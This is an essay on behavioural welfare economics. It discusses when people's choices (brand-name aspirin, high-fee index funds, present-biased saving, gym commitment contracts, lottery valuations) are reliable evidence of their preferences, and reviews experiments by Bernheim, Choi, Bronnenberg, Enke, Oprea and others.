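Someone who takes Bayer aspirin for a headache usually finds that the headache soon goes away, but she doesn't learn whether the pharmacy's own aspirin would have worked as well. *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?* (Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues, 2015) reports that in 2013 the American pharmacy chain CVS charged $6.29 for 100 Bayer tablets and $1.99 for 100 of its own with the same dose of the same ingredient. If she wrongly believes that the brand works better, she may never learn otherwise from experience, and the company that sells it has no reason to tell her.

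### What an advertisement can do

An advertisement for Bayer could affect this shopper in four ways. It could inform her that aspirin relieves headaches, or mislead her into thinking that Bayer works better than other aspirin. It could make Bayer the first box she notices on the shelf. Or it could change how much she enjoys the product, perhaps by making the familiar box a comfort to have in the house.

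Marketing makes people's choices better evidence of what they want when it informs them, and worse evidence when it gives them false beliefs. Drawing their attention to something can have either effect. A reminder that a cheaper brand exists helps people choose from the whole range, but a display by the till or a sponsored item at the top of a web page may lead them to take the first thing they see.

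If the advertisement changes her enjoyment, her choice may be sound. The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued in 1993 that an advertisement can itself be a good that adds to the value of the advertised product, much as butter adds to the value of bread. On this view, people who pay more for an advertised brand have the same tastes as before and need not be confused, because they are paying for a combination they like better. Beshears and colleagues introduce marketing with Tom Sawyer, who tricked his friends into paying him to let them paint a fence. If the boys enjoyed painting because Tom had made it seem a privilege, their enjoyment would be real under Becker and Murphy's account.

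The same goes for the drinker who prefers Pepsi in a blind test but buys Coke. Coke's advertising has linked the drink with family, friends and small-town America, and she may enjoy it more for that reason. The blind test measures how much she likes the drink without its label, but she buys it with the label. Her choice also passes Bernheim and Rangel's test for frames, which is to imagine that somebody else makes the decision. A friend who fetches her a drink can bring it in a Coke bottle, so the label is part of the good. The shop display that caught her eye is only a frame, because it adds nothing to a drink that someone else picked.

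This defence fails if she buys Coke because she believes it would win the blind test. An analyst could tell her the result and see what she buys next. If she keeps buying Coke, a mistake about the taste doesn't explain her choice. If she switches to Pepsi, she may have been wrong about what she was paying for, or the news may have spoiled a real pleasure. Bernheim and Taubinsky would let her decide how much an enjoyable illusion is worth to her, but they admit that asking people about their illusions without dispelling them is hard.

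### Index funds with different fees

An S&P 500 index fund aims to match the return on an index of large American companies' shares. Funds that track the same index earn nearly identical returns before fees, yet their annual charges range from 0.06% to 2%, and some also take an upfront sales charge of up to 5.75%. Choi, Laibson and Madrian (2010), in *Why Does the Law of One Price Fail?*, calculate that in 2007 private investors in these funds paid $206 million more in annual charges than they would have paid in the cheapest fund without a sales charge. This excess was 58% of the annual charges they paid.

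The fund industry responds that investors also pay for advice, customer service and access to other investments. To test this, Choi and his co-authors ran an experiment without any of those services. They asked 730 people to divide an imaginary $10,000 among four real S&P 500 index funds. The participants were 391 Harvard staff, 252 students on or near the MBA programme at the Wharton business school, and 87 mostly undergraduate students. Each staff member received whatever gain their chosen portfolio made over the following September. One randomly drawn student received a year's gain. Picking the most expensive fund instead of the cheapest reduced the value of a staff member's payment by $94.

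Everyone received the funds' prospectuses. The researchers randomly gave some people an extra page, which either listed the fees, listed each fund's past returns, or (for staff only) explained what an index fund is. The average fees on the $10,000 were:

| | Staff | MBA students | College students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest fund | $255 | $309 | $309 |
| Choosing at random | $431 | $443 | $443 |
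| Prospectuses only | $456 | $421 | $431 |
| With the page on fees | $432 | $366 | $410 |
| With the page on past returns | $450 | $440 | $486 |
| With the explanation of index funds | $441 | – | – |

Staff who received only the prospectuses did worse than if they had chosen at random. The page on fees helped a little, although the improvement among college students could be due to chance. Even with this page, only 9% of staff, 19% of MBA students and 10% of college students put all their money in the cheapest fund. The effort of looking up fees therefore explains only a small part of what people overpaid.

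The page on past returns imitated a common kind of fund advertisement. It showed college students a return of 5.9% a year for one of the two expensive funds and 1.3% for the cheapest. Both figures were correct, but the funds had opened on different dates, the expensive one when the index stood at 757 and the cheapest when it stood at 1,047, so the comparison was useless for predicting which would do better. College students who saw this page paid $55 more on average than those who did not. A seller can therefore mislead people by drawing their attention to a true number. Staff did not react to the page, possibly because they had already found the returns in the prospectuses.

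This experiment is better evidence of misunderstanding than of brand influence. Participants who had only the prospectuses rated brand recognition no higher than sixth among eleven influences on their decision, and Choi and colleagues mainly blame a lack of financial knowledge. Some participants said they wanted to diversify across funds, which achieves nothing when all the funds track the same shares.

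The people who paid higher fees in the experiment were less confident in their choice and more likely to say that they would change it on professional advice. This suggests that they weren't paying for the pleasure of owning a famous fund, though an investor could in principle enjoy that as the drinker enjoys her Coke.

### What pharmacists buy

One way to judge whether a brand is worth its price is to see what knowledgeable people buy when they have nothing to gain from the sale. Beshears and colleagues call the choices of trained people informed preferences, and want economists to give them extra weight when those people have no conflict of interest. A fund salesman has the training but also has a conflict of interest. Experts' purchases for their own homes are better evidence than their recommendations, because they bear the consequences if they choose badly for themselves.

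Bronnenberg and colleagues matched surveys of shoppers' knowledge and occupations to records of what American households bought between 2004 and 2011. They compared national brands with store brands that had the same active ingredient and form. National brands made up 26% of the average household's headache remedies but 9% of pharmacists'. The 9% may overstate how much pharmacists favor national brands, because store brands sometimes sell out and other members of the household also shop. In the few households where both shoppers were pharmacists, national brands made up 1.6%.

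The surveys asked people to name the active ingredients of five well-known brands. The average respondent was right 59% of the time, nurses 85%, pharmacists 89% and doctors 90%. Shoppers who knew none of the ingredients bought store brands a little over 60% of the time, compared with nearly 85% for those who knew all five. This difference alone proves little, because thrifty people may both buy store brands and read labels. Occupation is better evidence, because thrift is unlikely to lead people to become pharmacists.

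Experts might still differ from other shoppers in more than knowledge, for example in income. Richer households buy more national brands, so doctors' high pay should push them towards Bayer, but doctors, pharmacists and nurses all buy more store brands than lawyers do. Free samples and staff discounts don't seem to explain the pattern either, since it also appears among people who no longer work in health care.

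Health workers also don't seem to have a general taste for cheap products, because they are no more likely than others to buy store-brand salt, sugar or baking soda. For chefs, however, store brands make up 77% of purchases of these goods, compared with 60% for the average shopper.

Trust is harder to separate from knowledge. Shoppers who fully agreed that store-brand painkillers are "just as safe" were 21 percentage points more likely to buy them than those who did not. Among people who fully agreed and knew all the ingredients, education and occupation made little further difference, so experts seem to buy differently largely because they believe different things. Their trust could be misplaced, since some store-brand painkillers turned out in 2006 to be at risk of containing metal fragments. But a pharmacist can judge better than most people how much that risk matters.

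Bronnenberg and colleagues turn these comparisons into a measure of loss by assuming that a brand is really worth the same to informed and uninformed shoppers. A woman who believes that Bayer is worth $5 more to her than the CVS tablets will pay the $4.30 difference. If an informed shopper would value Bayer at only $1 more, perhaps for the packaging, the woman loses $3.30 by buying it. The researchers combine this approach with a model of prices and demand, and estimate that making everyone as well informed as a pharmacist or doctor would benefit buyers of headache remedies by 4% of their spending, if prices stayed the same.

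The assumption could be wrong for some shoppers. Painkillers have placebo effects that depend on the brand, so a woman who believes in Bayer may get more relief from it than a pharmacist would, and teaching her chemistry could leave her worse off. WJCT (2013), an American public radio station, carried a report in which one woman said that Bayer reminded her of her grandmother, and a lawyer had decided that working out the difference wasn't worth his time. Pharmacists' purchases don't reflect the woman's attachment to the brand, and the lawyer may be right about his time. Expert purchases are therefore a better guide to how often shoppers are mistaken than to whether a particular shopper is.

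Even experts buy national brands of most food and drink. Across 241 categories, being a chef reduces the chance of buying the national brand by an average of only 2%. National brands may taste better, or chefs may enjoy a familiar label as much as anyone else. Either way, an analyst has much less reason to be suspicious of these purchases than of aspirin purchases, although companies advertise both.

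### When education is also persuasion

Fund companies, painkiller makers, and employers who encourage workers to hold company stock clearly have an interest in what people buy. A government that urges people to save, or a teacher of personal finance, is harder to classify. Neither is selling anything, but both may want people to make a particular choice.

Bernheim imagines a government campaign that shows happy retirees on cruise ships. Without it, Norman, who knows little about finance, would save nothing. With it, he saves 10% of his income, although the advertisements teach him nothing. Bernheim excludes both choices from the welfare-relevant domain because Norman doesn't understand his options in either case. As a benchmark, he proposes a session with an adviser who explains the consequences of each savings rate without recommending one. If Norman then chooses 8%, and would choose 10%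 over saving nothing, the campaign has left him better off, but his choice of 10% is still poor evidence of what he wants.

Real financial courses usually mix explanation with encouragement. Employers keep them short, so teachers rely on simple rules and stirring messages. In *A Method for Evaluating the Quality of Financial Decision Making*, Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi (2014) found that a full course on compound interest did not make people better off on average. They also tested one version without the motivational rhetoric and another with the rhetoric but almost none of the substance.

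The substance improved test scores, while the rhetoric raised the amount people would pay for investments, even if they already overestimated compound growth. Suppose one person values an investment at $4 too little and another at $2 too much. If a rousing talk adds $2 to both valuations, the first is now $2 too low and the second $4 too high. The average valuation has moved in the right direction, but their combined expected loss, which depends on the squares of these errors, is unchanged (16 + 4 = 4 + 16).

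People who received the substance without the rhetoric relied less on simple interest, the most common mistake, but made other mistakes instead. *Evaluating Deliberative Competence* (Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi, 2022), a later version of the research, compared a course that included practice and feedback with one that did not. The two courses looked equally good on test scores and the direction of people's choices, but only the course with practice reduced the average bias in people's valuations.

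An analyst should therefore ask how a message affected people's understanding, whoever sent it. The sender's interest is a useful warning, because a company that profits from a mistake has a motive to encourage it, but well-meaning teachers can also change choices without improving them. If a course on investment risk leads both timid and reckless investors to buy more shares, it has probably persuaded them more than taught them. But when nearly everyone starts with the same error, good teaching will also move their choices in the same direction.

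## Choices between the present and the future

Beshears and colleagues raise two doubts about choices between the present and the future. A person may discount the future at a steady rate that seems too high. Or her rate may change as the moment of choice approaches, so that she makes a plan and then drops it.

### Whether a steady discount rate deserves respect

A discount rate measures how much less weight a person gives to well-being for each year it lies in the future. Households' saving behaviour implies a rate of about 5% a year. At that rate, a benefit 50 years away counts for about 9% of the same benefit today. The Stern review, a 2006 British report on the economics of climate change, used a rate of 0.1%, at which the future benefit counts for 95%. The choice between such rates largely determines how much a government should spend on preventing global warming.

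The Stern review argued that the welfare of future generations matters as much as our own, so the only reason to discount it is the small chance that humanity will not survive. A similar argument applies to a single life. Happiness at 70 seems worth as much as happiness at 30, so perhaps a person should discount future happiness only for the risk of dying first. That risk is far too small to explain a 5% discount rate. In 1996, a 40-year-old American had about a 0.22% chance of dying within the year.

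However, the Stern review's figure is about fairness between people. A woman who saves little for her own old age has expressed no view about how much people born in 2100 should matter. A discount rate of 5% also doesn't show that she is mistaken about her own life. If she knows what living on a small pension would be like and still prefers to spend the money now, an analyst who replaces her 5% with 0.22% is rejecting her standards. A steady discount rate, even a high one, is therefore weak evidence of a gap between her revealed and normative preferences.

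### When the rate changes as the moment nears

People also tend to discount more steeply over short periods than over long ones. The most widely used model of this pattern is quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which David Laibson, one of the researchers behind the 2008 paper, popularised in the 1990s. It multiplies costs and benefits that arrive now, one period from now, two periods from now and so on by these weights:

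1, βδ, βδ<sup>2</sup>, βδ<sup>3</sup>, …

Neither β nor δ can be more than 1. The factor δ is ordinary discounting, which reduces the weight of an outcome by the same proportion for each further period of delay. The factor β reduces the weight of every future outcome once, regardless of the delay. If β is 1, the discount rate is steady, and if β is less than 1, the person has present bias.

Beshears and colleagues give the example of an investment that reduces well-being by 4 units and raises it by 6 units one period later. They set β to 1/2 and δ to 1, so future well-being counts half as much as present well-being, whether it is one period away or ten.

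| When she decides | Cost | Benefit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In advance | −½ × 4 = −2 | ½ × 6 = 3 | +1 |
| At the moment of action | −4 | ½ × 6 = 3 | −1 |

When she plans ahead, the cost and the benefit are both in the future, so β halves both and the benefit still looks larger. At the moment of action, the cost counts in full but the benefit still counts for half. She therefore plans to invest but doesn't follow through unless something binds her to the plan. Neither the investment nor her information about it has changed.

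With these values of β and δ, she reverses her decision whenever the benefit is between 4 and 8. If the benefit is less than 4, she rejects the investment both in advance and at the moment of action. If it is more than 8, she accepts it both times.

### The long-run criterion and structural estimation

Many economists judge the person's welfare by the plan. Under the long-run criterion, they set β to 1 when they measure welfare, so that only δ discounts the future. The investment is then worth −4 + 6 = +2, and the person loses 2 units by not making it. In effect, they keep choices made in advance in the welfare-relevant domain and exclude those made at the moment of action.

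Analysts can apply this criterion to real data through structural estimation. They write down a behavioural model that includes both people's preferences and the errors or biases that affect their choices, and estimate its parameters from what people do. They then apply normative axioms, which are assumptions about which parameters represent people's interests.

Suppose an analyst estimates from data on saving and borrowing that β is 0.7 and δ is 0.95 a year, and wants to know whether people would benefit from giving up 10 units of well-being today to get 15 units in ten years. The answer depends on the axiom:

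| Axiom | Value today of the later benefit | Worth 10 units? |
|---|---|---|
| Respect both β and δ | 0.7 × 0.95<sup>10</sup> × 15 = 6.3 | No |
| Respect δ only (the long-run criterion) | 0.95<sup>10</sup> × 15 = 9.0 | No |
| Discount only for a 0.22% yearly risk of death | 0.9978<sup>10</sup> × 15 = 14.7 | Yes |

Better data would help the analyst estimate β and δ more accurately, but would not show which axiom to use. Beshears and colleagues like the method because it forces researchers to state their assumptions about bias, but they warn that it takes a lot of resources and that its results may be wrong if the behavioural model is wrong.

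### Whether the plan is better than the impulse

Bernheim objects that the same equations allow the opposite reading. Perhaps people are happiest living in the moment and tend to over-intellectualise when they think about the future. If so, the value of −1 at the moment of action is correct and the plan is mistaken. Both readings predict the same behaviour, so we cannot determine which is right from data on what people choose.

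He points out that many cultures value living in the moment, and that popular wisdom says people on their deathbeds regret working too much, not too little. He wonders whether economists who favour the long-run criterion are successful workaholics who think everyone else should be more like them. Bernheim and Taubinsky prefer the term "present focus" to "present bias", because calling the pattern a bias assumes the plan is right.

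Perhaps neither choice is a mistake, and people have different preferences at different times. In 1998, Laibson, Repetto and Tobacman treated a person at each date as a separate individual and judged outcomes by the Pareto criterion, under which a change is an improvement if it helps at least one of these individuals and harms none. They had to assume that each individual is indifferent to the past. Bernheim thinks this is probably false, since people value their past experiences. The assumption is also impossible to check from choices, because nobody can choose their own past.

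Defenders of the long-run criterion can point out that people who drop a plan often regret it, but this regret isn't a neutral judgement of the two choices. The woman in the example looks back at a time when the cost would be behind her and the benefit of 6 would be arriving. Someone who gives extra weight to whatever is immediate will favour the investment at that point, so her regret may come from the same present bias that made her reject it earlier.

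Bernheim discusses a similar case in which Norma drinks wine at a party and says she wishes she could stop herself from drinking so much. If she is sincere, she would commit to soda beforehand given the chance. Her remark therefore shows that her choices conflict, but it doesn't show which one is better for her.

Bernheim still considers addiction a problem, because there is separate evidence that addicts misjudge what they are choosing. A system in the brain learns which cues tend to come before a reward. Addictive drugs make it exaggerate this connection, so when a user sees something associated with the drug, the system overestimates the reward. Bernheim and Rangel count this as characterization failure and exclude choices addicts make when such cues are present. But this evidence is specific to addiction, so it gives no reason to exclude someone's choice to stay at home rather than go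 to the gym.

### Demand for commitment

People's willingness to restrict their own future choices might be better evidence than regret. Suppose a woman signs a contract under which she will lose $80 if she goes to the gym fewer than twelve times next month, and gain nothing if she succeeds. If she expected to go anyway, or didn't mind changing her mind, the contract would be useless to her. Signing it suggests that she expects to be tempted and wants to stick to her plan.

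Bernheim and Taubinsky reply that a person can sign such a contract only in advance, when she already favours the plan. The woman in the 2008 example would give up almost 1 unit of well-being in advance to bind herself to investing, but at the moment of action she would give up almost 1 unit to escape that commitment. An analyst who counts only the first choice has assumed that the plan is right.

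Imagining that someone else makes the decision doesn't help. In a 2008 lecture, Bernheim considers the rule that a planner should do whatever the person would do in the planner's place. Under this rule, the right policy for someone whose choices change over time would depend on when the planner decided. A planner who decided on Monday would make the investment for her, but one who waited until Tuesday would not, even if she never knew when the planner decided.

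Gyms are useful for studying commitment because the effort of exercise is immediate and most of the benefits come later. Beshears and colleagues cite a 2006 study of gym contracts by DellaVigna and Malmendier as part of the evidence that people discount more steeply over short periods. But a contract alone can be hard to interpret. A member who pays a flat monthly fee and seldom goes may have been trying to control her future behaviour by making each visit free, or she may just have overestimated how often she would go.

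In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022) offered people commitment contracts for gym attendance and used a separate task to measure how inconsistent people were over time and how inconsistent they thought they were. Many people accepted contracts to go more often, and these contracts increased their attendance. But about half of those who accepted a contract to go more also accepted one to go less, which is of no use to someone who wants to overcome a temptation to stay at home. Accepting a contract also had little relation to either measure of inconsistency.

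Much of the demand for commitment therefore seems to come from people who are unsure what the contracts are worth to them. This weakens the argument from commitment even for an analyst who thinks plans should take priority, since signing a contract may reveal little about a person's plan.

### Ranking options without taking sides

Bernheim and Rangel's unambiguous choice relation, a rule for handling conflicting choices, lets an analyst avoid choosing between the plan and the impulse. It ranks option *x* above option *y* if and only if the person never chooses *y* when *x* is available within the welfare-relevant domain.

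Bernheim and Rangel prove that this is the only relation that satisfies three conditions:

- It never ranks options in a circle, with *x* above *y*, *y* above *z*, and *z* above *x*.
- If the person never chooses *y* when *x* is available, *x* ranks above *y*.
- If the person chooses *x* from a menu, and the analyst has kept that choice in the domain, no other option on the menu ranks above *x*.

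An analyst who had evidence that the choice was a mistake should already have excluded it from the domain. This is the reason for the third condition, which may otherwise look too generous to the chooser.

If the analyst keeps both of the woman's choices in the 2008 example, the relation leaves investing and not investing unranked, because she chose to invest when she decided in advance but turned it down at the moment of action. This doesn't mean the two options are equally good. If they were, a slightly larger benefit would make investing better, but they remain unranked if the benefit rises from 6 to 7. Investing ranks above not investing only when the benefit passes 8, because she then chooses to invest both times.

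The relation can still show how much is at stake. Bernheim and Taubinsky imagine that Norma prefers salad to pizza when choosing lunch in advance, but prefers pizza at lunchtime. Suppose salad is worth 74 cents more to her than pizza in advance, and pizza is worth 49 cents more than salad at lunchtime. She would then choose salad plus 50 cents over pizza at either time, and pizza plus 75 cents over salad at either time. We can't say which lunch is better for her, but we can say the difference is worth less than a dollar. When the stakes are much larger, this answer is less useful, and the analyst has more reason to look for evidence that one of the choices is mistaken.

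### Impatience caused by complexity

Some choices that look impatient have little to do with how people feel about waiting. In many experiments, researchers ask people how much money today they would value as much as, say, $50 in a year. People usually discount heavily for short delays, but much less for each further month. In *Complexity and Time* (2025), Enke, Graeber and Oprea tested whether this pattern arises because delayed payments are hard to value.

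They gave 500 people these questions along with matching ones that involved no delay. For example, one question asked people to value $50 paid in twelve months, and its match asked them to value $50 "shrunk" by 4% twelve times and paid immediately. The second payment is worth 50 × 0.96<sup>12</sup> = $30.64 to anyone, however patient, so any other answer is an arithmetic error.

People made the same pattern of choices as before, undervaluing payments that had shrunk a few times and overvaluing those that had shrunk many times. With real delays, the annual discount rate implied by their answers fell by 5.6 percentage points for each additional year. With shrinking payments, it fell by 4.8 points for every twelve additional steps, or 86% as much. People's answers to the two kinds of question had a correlation of 0.34.

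Two further tests support this explanation. In a separate group of 645 people, the discount rate fell only about a tenth as much for decisions that people were sure of and made consistently as for other decisions. Confidence is an imperfect sign of whether someone has made an error, but inconsistent answers to a repeated question also predicted the pattern. The researchers then made the questions harder for another group, for example by writing $40 as (4 × 8/2) + (8 × 9/2) − 12 and allowing only 25 seconds. These people discounted even more heavily for short delays. Earlier, Enke and Graeber (2021) found that people who were nervous about making mistakes were twice as likely to follow expert advice to be more patient.

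These results are a reason to be cautious about structural estimation. When Enke and colleagues fitted the quasi-hyperbolic model to the shrinking payments, they estimated β at 0.85. An economist would normally interpret this as present bias, although nobody had to wait for anything. Setting β to 1 would correct these valuations, but the economist would still be wrong about their cause. People who made these errors might benefit from a calculator, but not from a commitment contract.

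But complexity does not explain everything. When Enke and colleagues delayed both the earlier and the later payment by the same four to six months, people became more patient, and their implied annual discount rates fell by 3 to 4 percentage points. This effect was no stronger among people who were unsure of their answers. With shrinking payments, the equivalent change had the opposite effect.

The woman in the 2008 example reverses her decision in the same way, since her cost and benefit are always one period apart and only their distance from the present changes. The experiments therefore suggest that such reversals are real, but much smaller than the overall pattern of discounting would imply. This may not hold outside the laboratory, because most of the delayed payments were hypothetical. Real vouchers for food deliveries gave similar results, but a small voucher is much less tempting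 than a cigarette or an evening on the sofa.

### Conflict without misunderstanding

Present bias can cause mistakes when people misjudge what they will do later. Suppose the benefit in the 2008 example is 9, and the woman can invest on any day she likes. Investing today is worth −4 + 4.5 = +0.5 to her. Investing tomorrow seems to be worth −2 + 4.5 = +2.5, so she decides to wait. She faces the same choice every day, so she keeps waiting and never invests. If she had realised this would happen, she would have invested on the first day, because 0.5 is more than the 0 she gets from never investing.

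Her delay is a mistake by Bernheim's two-part definition because she has a false belief about what will happen if she waits, and she would choose differently without it. An analyst can reach this conclusion without adopting the long-run criterion. The analyst can look for the false belief by asking her when she expects to invest. The employees who planned to raise their retirement contributions within two months, and almost never did, may have made the same mistake.

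With a benefit of 6, the woman may be making no such mistake. She may know the cost and the benefit, understand the arithmetic, and correctly predict that she will change her mind. She will still favour investing when she considers it ahead of time and reject it when the time comes. The same could be true of someone who means to stop watching videos at ten o'clock and is still watching at midnight.

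With the other four markers, where a choice is suspect because it was passive, complicated, unfamiliar or heavily marketed, an analyst can usually look for something the person overlooked or got wrong, and see what she chooses once she knows about it. When a person's plans conflict with her later choices, more information may leave the conflict unchanged. An analyst who still wants to say which choice is better for her has to decide whether the plan or the impulse should count for more.

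## How well tests for unreliable choices perform

A marker gives an analyst a reason to look closely at a choice. Deciding whether to exclude the choice takes a further test, which may miss a bad choice or flag a good one. It is hard to measure how often this happens, because economists need such tests most where nobody knows the right answer. Bernheim and colleagues got around the problem by building pairs of tasks that look alike, of which only one has a right answer. In experiments with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions, they evaluated three tests:

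- A comprehension check asks people what their options are and what each leads to. Failing it is evidence of characterization failure.
- A confidence question asks people how sure they are about a choice. The analyst distrusts choices that people are unsure about.
- Pattern matching compares a task with a similar one in which a certain pattern of behaviour has to be an error. If the pattern appears in both, the analyst concludes that it is probably an error in the original task too.

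A comprehension check covers only the facts the analyst thinks to ask about. A confidence question might also detect problems that people notice in themselves, such as having ignored some of their options. Pattern matching might detect problems they don't notice.

### Lotteries and their riskless copies

Suppose you can choose between two bags of tickets, and the experimenters will draw one ticket from the bag you pick. Every ticket in the first bag pays $23. In the second bag, 80% of the tickets pay $30 and the rest pay nothing. The second bag is worth $24 on average, but you might reasonably prefer the certain $23, so this task has no right answer.

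In the riskless copy, the first bag still pays $23, but every ticket in the second bag now pays "0.8 × $30", which is $24 for certain. Anyone who prefers more money to less makes a mistake by taking the first bag.

Bernheim and colleagues used these tasks to study two patterns that are hard to reconcile with standard economic theory. One is small-stakes risk aversion, a preference for the certain sum even when only a few dollars are at stake. The certain sum was $1 more than the lottery's average payout in half the tasks and $1 less in the other half. A person indifferent to risk would therefore take the certain sum 50% of the time, but people took it about 75% of the time.

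The other pattern, the common ratio effect, appears when the experimenters reduce both chances of winning by the same proportion. The certain $23 might become a 20% chance of $23, while the 80% chance of $30 becomes a 16% chance of $30. Under expected utility theory, anyone who took the $23 before should still take the safer option. In the experiments, the share of people choosing the safer option fell by about 15 percentage points. Economists disagree about whether each pattern reflects a taste or a mistake.

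### What a comprehension check catches

For each bag, participants filled in a table with the chance of drawing each colour and the amount it paid. Some did this just before each choice, and others after they had made all their choices. In the riskless copies, the tables that people filled in beforehand predicted mistakes well. Per 1,000 choices, the results were:

| | Right choice | Wrong choice | Total |
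|---|---|---|---|
| Table correct | 745 | 27 | 772 |
| Error in the table | 149 | 79 | 228 |
| Total | 894 | 106 | 1,000 |

People chose wrongly about 35% of the time when their table had an error (79 ÷ 228), compared with 3.5% when it was correct (27 ÷ 772). But the check missed 27 of the 106 wrong choices, about a quarter.

These misses are surprising, because someone who has correctly written down what both bags pay only has to pick the larger number. Bernheim and colleagues suspect that some people did not trust their own arithmetic and preferred an amount they could read. To test this, they varied which bag required a calculation. When the second bag paid more, people chose it 93% of the time if only the first bag required a calculation, but 84% of the time if only the second did. When the first bag paid more, however, which bag required the calculation made almost no difference.

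The check also flagged 149 choices that were right. Bernheim and colleagues are not very worried about these, because they think a person who misunderstands the options can choose well only by luck. That seems a little harsh, since people with errors in their tables were right 65% of the time, while random guessing would be right half the time. Some of them probably understood enough to choose well, for example because they got an amount slightly wrong but still knew which was larger.

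With the lotteries, people made errors in 11% of the tables. They took the certain sum 75% of the time when their table was correct and 67% of the time when it was not. The common ratio effect was also larger when the table was correct, so misunderstandings of this kind don't explain that effect or the preference for the certain sum.

Participants may still misunderstand lotteries in other ways, and the check probably misses more misunderstandings here than with two fixed payments, because a lottery is harder to think through. Some participants faced the same lottery twice, once with the safer option worth $1 more than the lottery on average and once with it worth $1 less. In 6% of these pairs, they chose the lottery when the safer option was worth more, and the safer option when it was worth less. Perhaps they hardly cared which they got, but it is difficult to treat both choices as good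 evidence of what they wanted. The tables contained an error in only a quarter of these inconsistent pairs.

Asking more questions might not help. One person may care about a lottery's average payout while another cares only about the chance of getting nothing. If the analyst asks both people for the average payout, a wrong answer from the second person doesn't show that she misunderstood anything that matters to her. Even a perfect set of questions would miss someone who understands every option but considers only a few of them when choosing.

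### Two broader tests that contradict each other

Participants also rated their confidence in each choice from 0 to 100. Bernheim and colleagues treated choices rated below 50 as doubtful, which made up 11% of the lottery choices. They then compared the conclusions an analyst would draw from each test. In the table below, the common ratio effect is the fall in the share of participants choosing the safer option after both chances of winning shrink, so a negative number means the share rose.

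| Test | Choices | Took the certain sum | Common ratio effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Lotteries, table correct | 75% | 15 points |
| | Lotteries, error in table | 67% | 8 points |
| Confidence | Lotteries, 50 or higher | 78% | 19 points |
| | Lotteries, below 50 | 43% | −15 points |
| Pattern matching | All lotteries | 76% | 17 points |
| | Riskless copies | 64% | 14 points |

An analyst who relies on confidence would conclude that caution is a real preference and that people who don't show it are making mistakes. An analyst who relies on pattern matching would instead see caution about lotteries as an error, because people also favoured the first bag in the riskless copies, where there was no risk to avoid.

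At least one of the two tests probably doesn't measure what it is supposed to. Both might be right and be detecting different kinds of mistake, but then cautious and incautious choices would be equally suspect, and the analyst would have little evidence left of how people feel about risk.

### Why people say they lack confidence

A low confidence rating is evidence against a choice only if the person means that she might have chosen badly. To find out what people mean, Bernheim and colleagues gave 600 participants eight possible reasons for being less than fully confident, each illustrated with a story about Chris, who is choosing between two social events. Participants rated how well each reason explained their own doubts.

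Four of the reasons imply that a better choice may have been possible: the person may have misunderstood the options, misapplied her own criteria, not thought hard enough about what she wanted, or used an unreliable shortcut. The other four do not imply this: she may see several reasonable ways to think about what she wants, be unsure how she will feel about the outcome, be unable to know what her chosen option will yield, or find the options almost equally good.

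For lotteries, a reason implying that a better choice was possible ranked first in only 22% of cases, while a reason without that implication ranked first in 87%. (The figures exceed 100% because of ties.) In half of all cases, the top reason was that people could not know what their chosen option would pay. This would explain why low confidence was associated with taking the lottery. Someone who picks an 80% chance of $30 may be sure that she wants it and still not feel confident, because she could end up with nothing.

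For the riskless copies, reasons implying that a better choice was possible came top in 52% of cases. The same question therefore seems to measure different things in different tasks. Changing it to ask how certain people were that they had made their "best decision" didn't solve the problem, because such reasons still came top for only 38% of the lottery choices.

Enke and Graeber (2026), in *A Note on "When Are Decisions Improvable?"*, interpret the answers differently. Someone who says she is unsure because she can't know what she will get may mean that this uncertainty makes it hard to tell which option she prefers. Enke and Graeber repeated the survey with 206 people, and this was again the top reason about half the time. When asked what they meant by it, people answered 74% of the time that not knowing the payout made them unsure which lottery they preferred. The rest of the time, they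 meant only that they didn't know how much money they would get.

Enke and Graeber are probably right about many of these people, and one of Bernheim and colleagues' own figures supports them. An estimated 26% of the people who took a guaranteed sum were less than fully confident mainly because they could not know what their chosen option would pay, even though that amount was fixed. Some may have misread the question or forgotten what they chose, but others may have meant that the lottery they turned down was hard to value.

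Even on this interpretation, low confidence is not a reliable sign of a mistake. A man may know exactly how much he dislikes risk but feel unsure because he can't work out which option suits him. A planner with the same information but better arithmetic could choose better for him. Another man may also feel unsure, but because he doesn't know how much he dislikes risk. If he allows for this as sensibly as anyone could, a planner with the same information could not improve on his choice.

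Enke and Graeber accept this. They say nobody proposed confidence as a general way to detect mistakes, but concede that their earlier work was sometimes imprecise about this. They would call a pattern a mistake only when several independent methods agree, as they believe happened in their research with Ryan Oprea on delayed payments.

High confidence doesn't prove that a choice is good. Workers who misjudge the risk of their employer's stock, for example, may have no doubts about buying it.

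### Oprea's riskless mirrors

Much of the attention to pattern matching came from an experiment in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024). Participants valued sets of 100 boxes. In one set, 90 boxes contained $25 and 10 were empty. When the set was a lottery, participants would receive the contents of one box opened at random. When it was what Oprea calls a "deterministic mirror", they would receive the total in all the boxes divided by 100, which is $22.50 for certain.

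People valued the lotteries much as prospect theory predicts. This theory, which Kahneman developed with Amos Tversky, is the most influential psychological account of choices about risk. People valued small chances of a gain at more than the average payout and large chances at less. With losses, they did the reverse. They also gave losses more weight than gains of the same size.

But participants made the same errors with the mirrors. In the main experiment, the pattern involving large and small chances was 97% as strong for mirrors as for lotteries, and the extra weight on losses was 80% as strong. People who showed these patterns more strongly in lotteries also tended to do so in mirrors, with a correlation of 0.62. Among students who could win five times as much, the percentages were lower, at 82% for the pattern involving chances and 54% for the extra weight on losses.

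Oprea concluded that the patterns are largely mistakes, which people make because lotteries and mirrors are both hard to value. Economists should therefore not treat the patterns as preferences when they judge what is good for people. If this is right, many insurance and investment choices may be poor evidence of how much risk people want to take.

*Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity: Comment* (Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues, 2025) attributes the result to a confusing experiment. Three-quarters of the participants got at least one comprehension question wrong. Among the rest, the median valuation of each mirror was at or close to the correct amount, but median valuations of lotteries still followed prospect theory. The blog Data Colada reports that 21% of participants gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 more than a 90% chance, compared with about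 3% in earlier studies.

Careless answers can produce the pattern that prospect theory predicts. Suppose people choose at random from a list of prices between $0 and $25, averaging about $12.50. On average, they will overvalue a 10% chance of $25 by about $10 and undervalue a 90% chance by about $10. They will do this for both lotteries and mirrors, which would help produce the correlation that Oprea found. When people choose between two options instead, random answers push the results towards 50% and don't create the same pattern. George Wu, one of the critics, ran an experiment of this kind and found that people treated lotteries and mirrors very differently.

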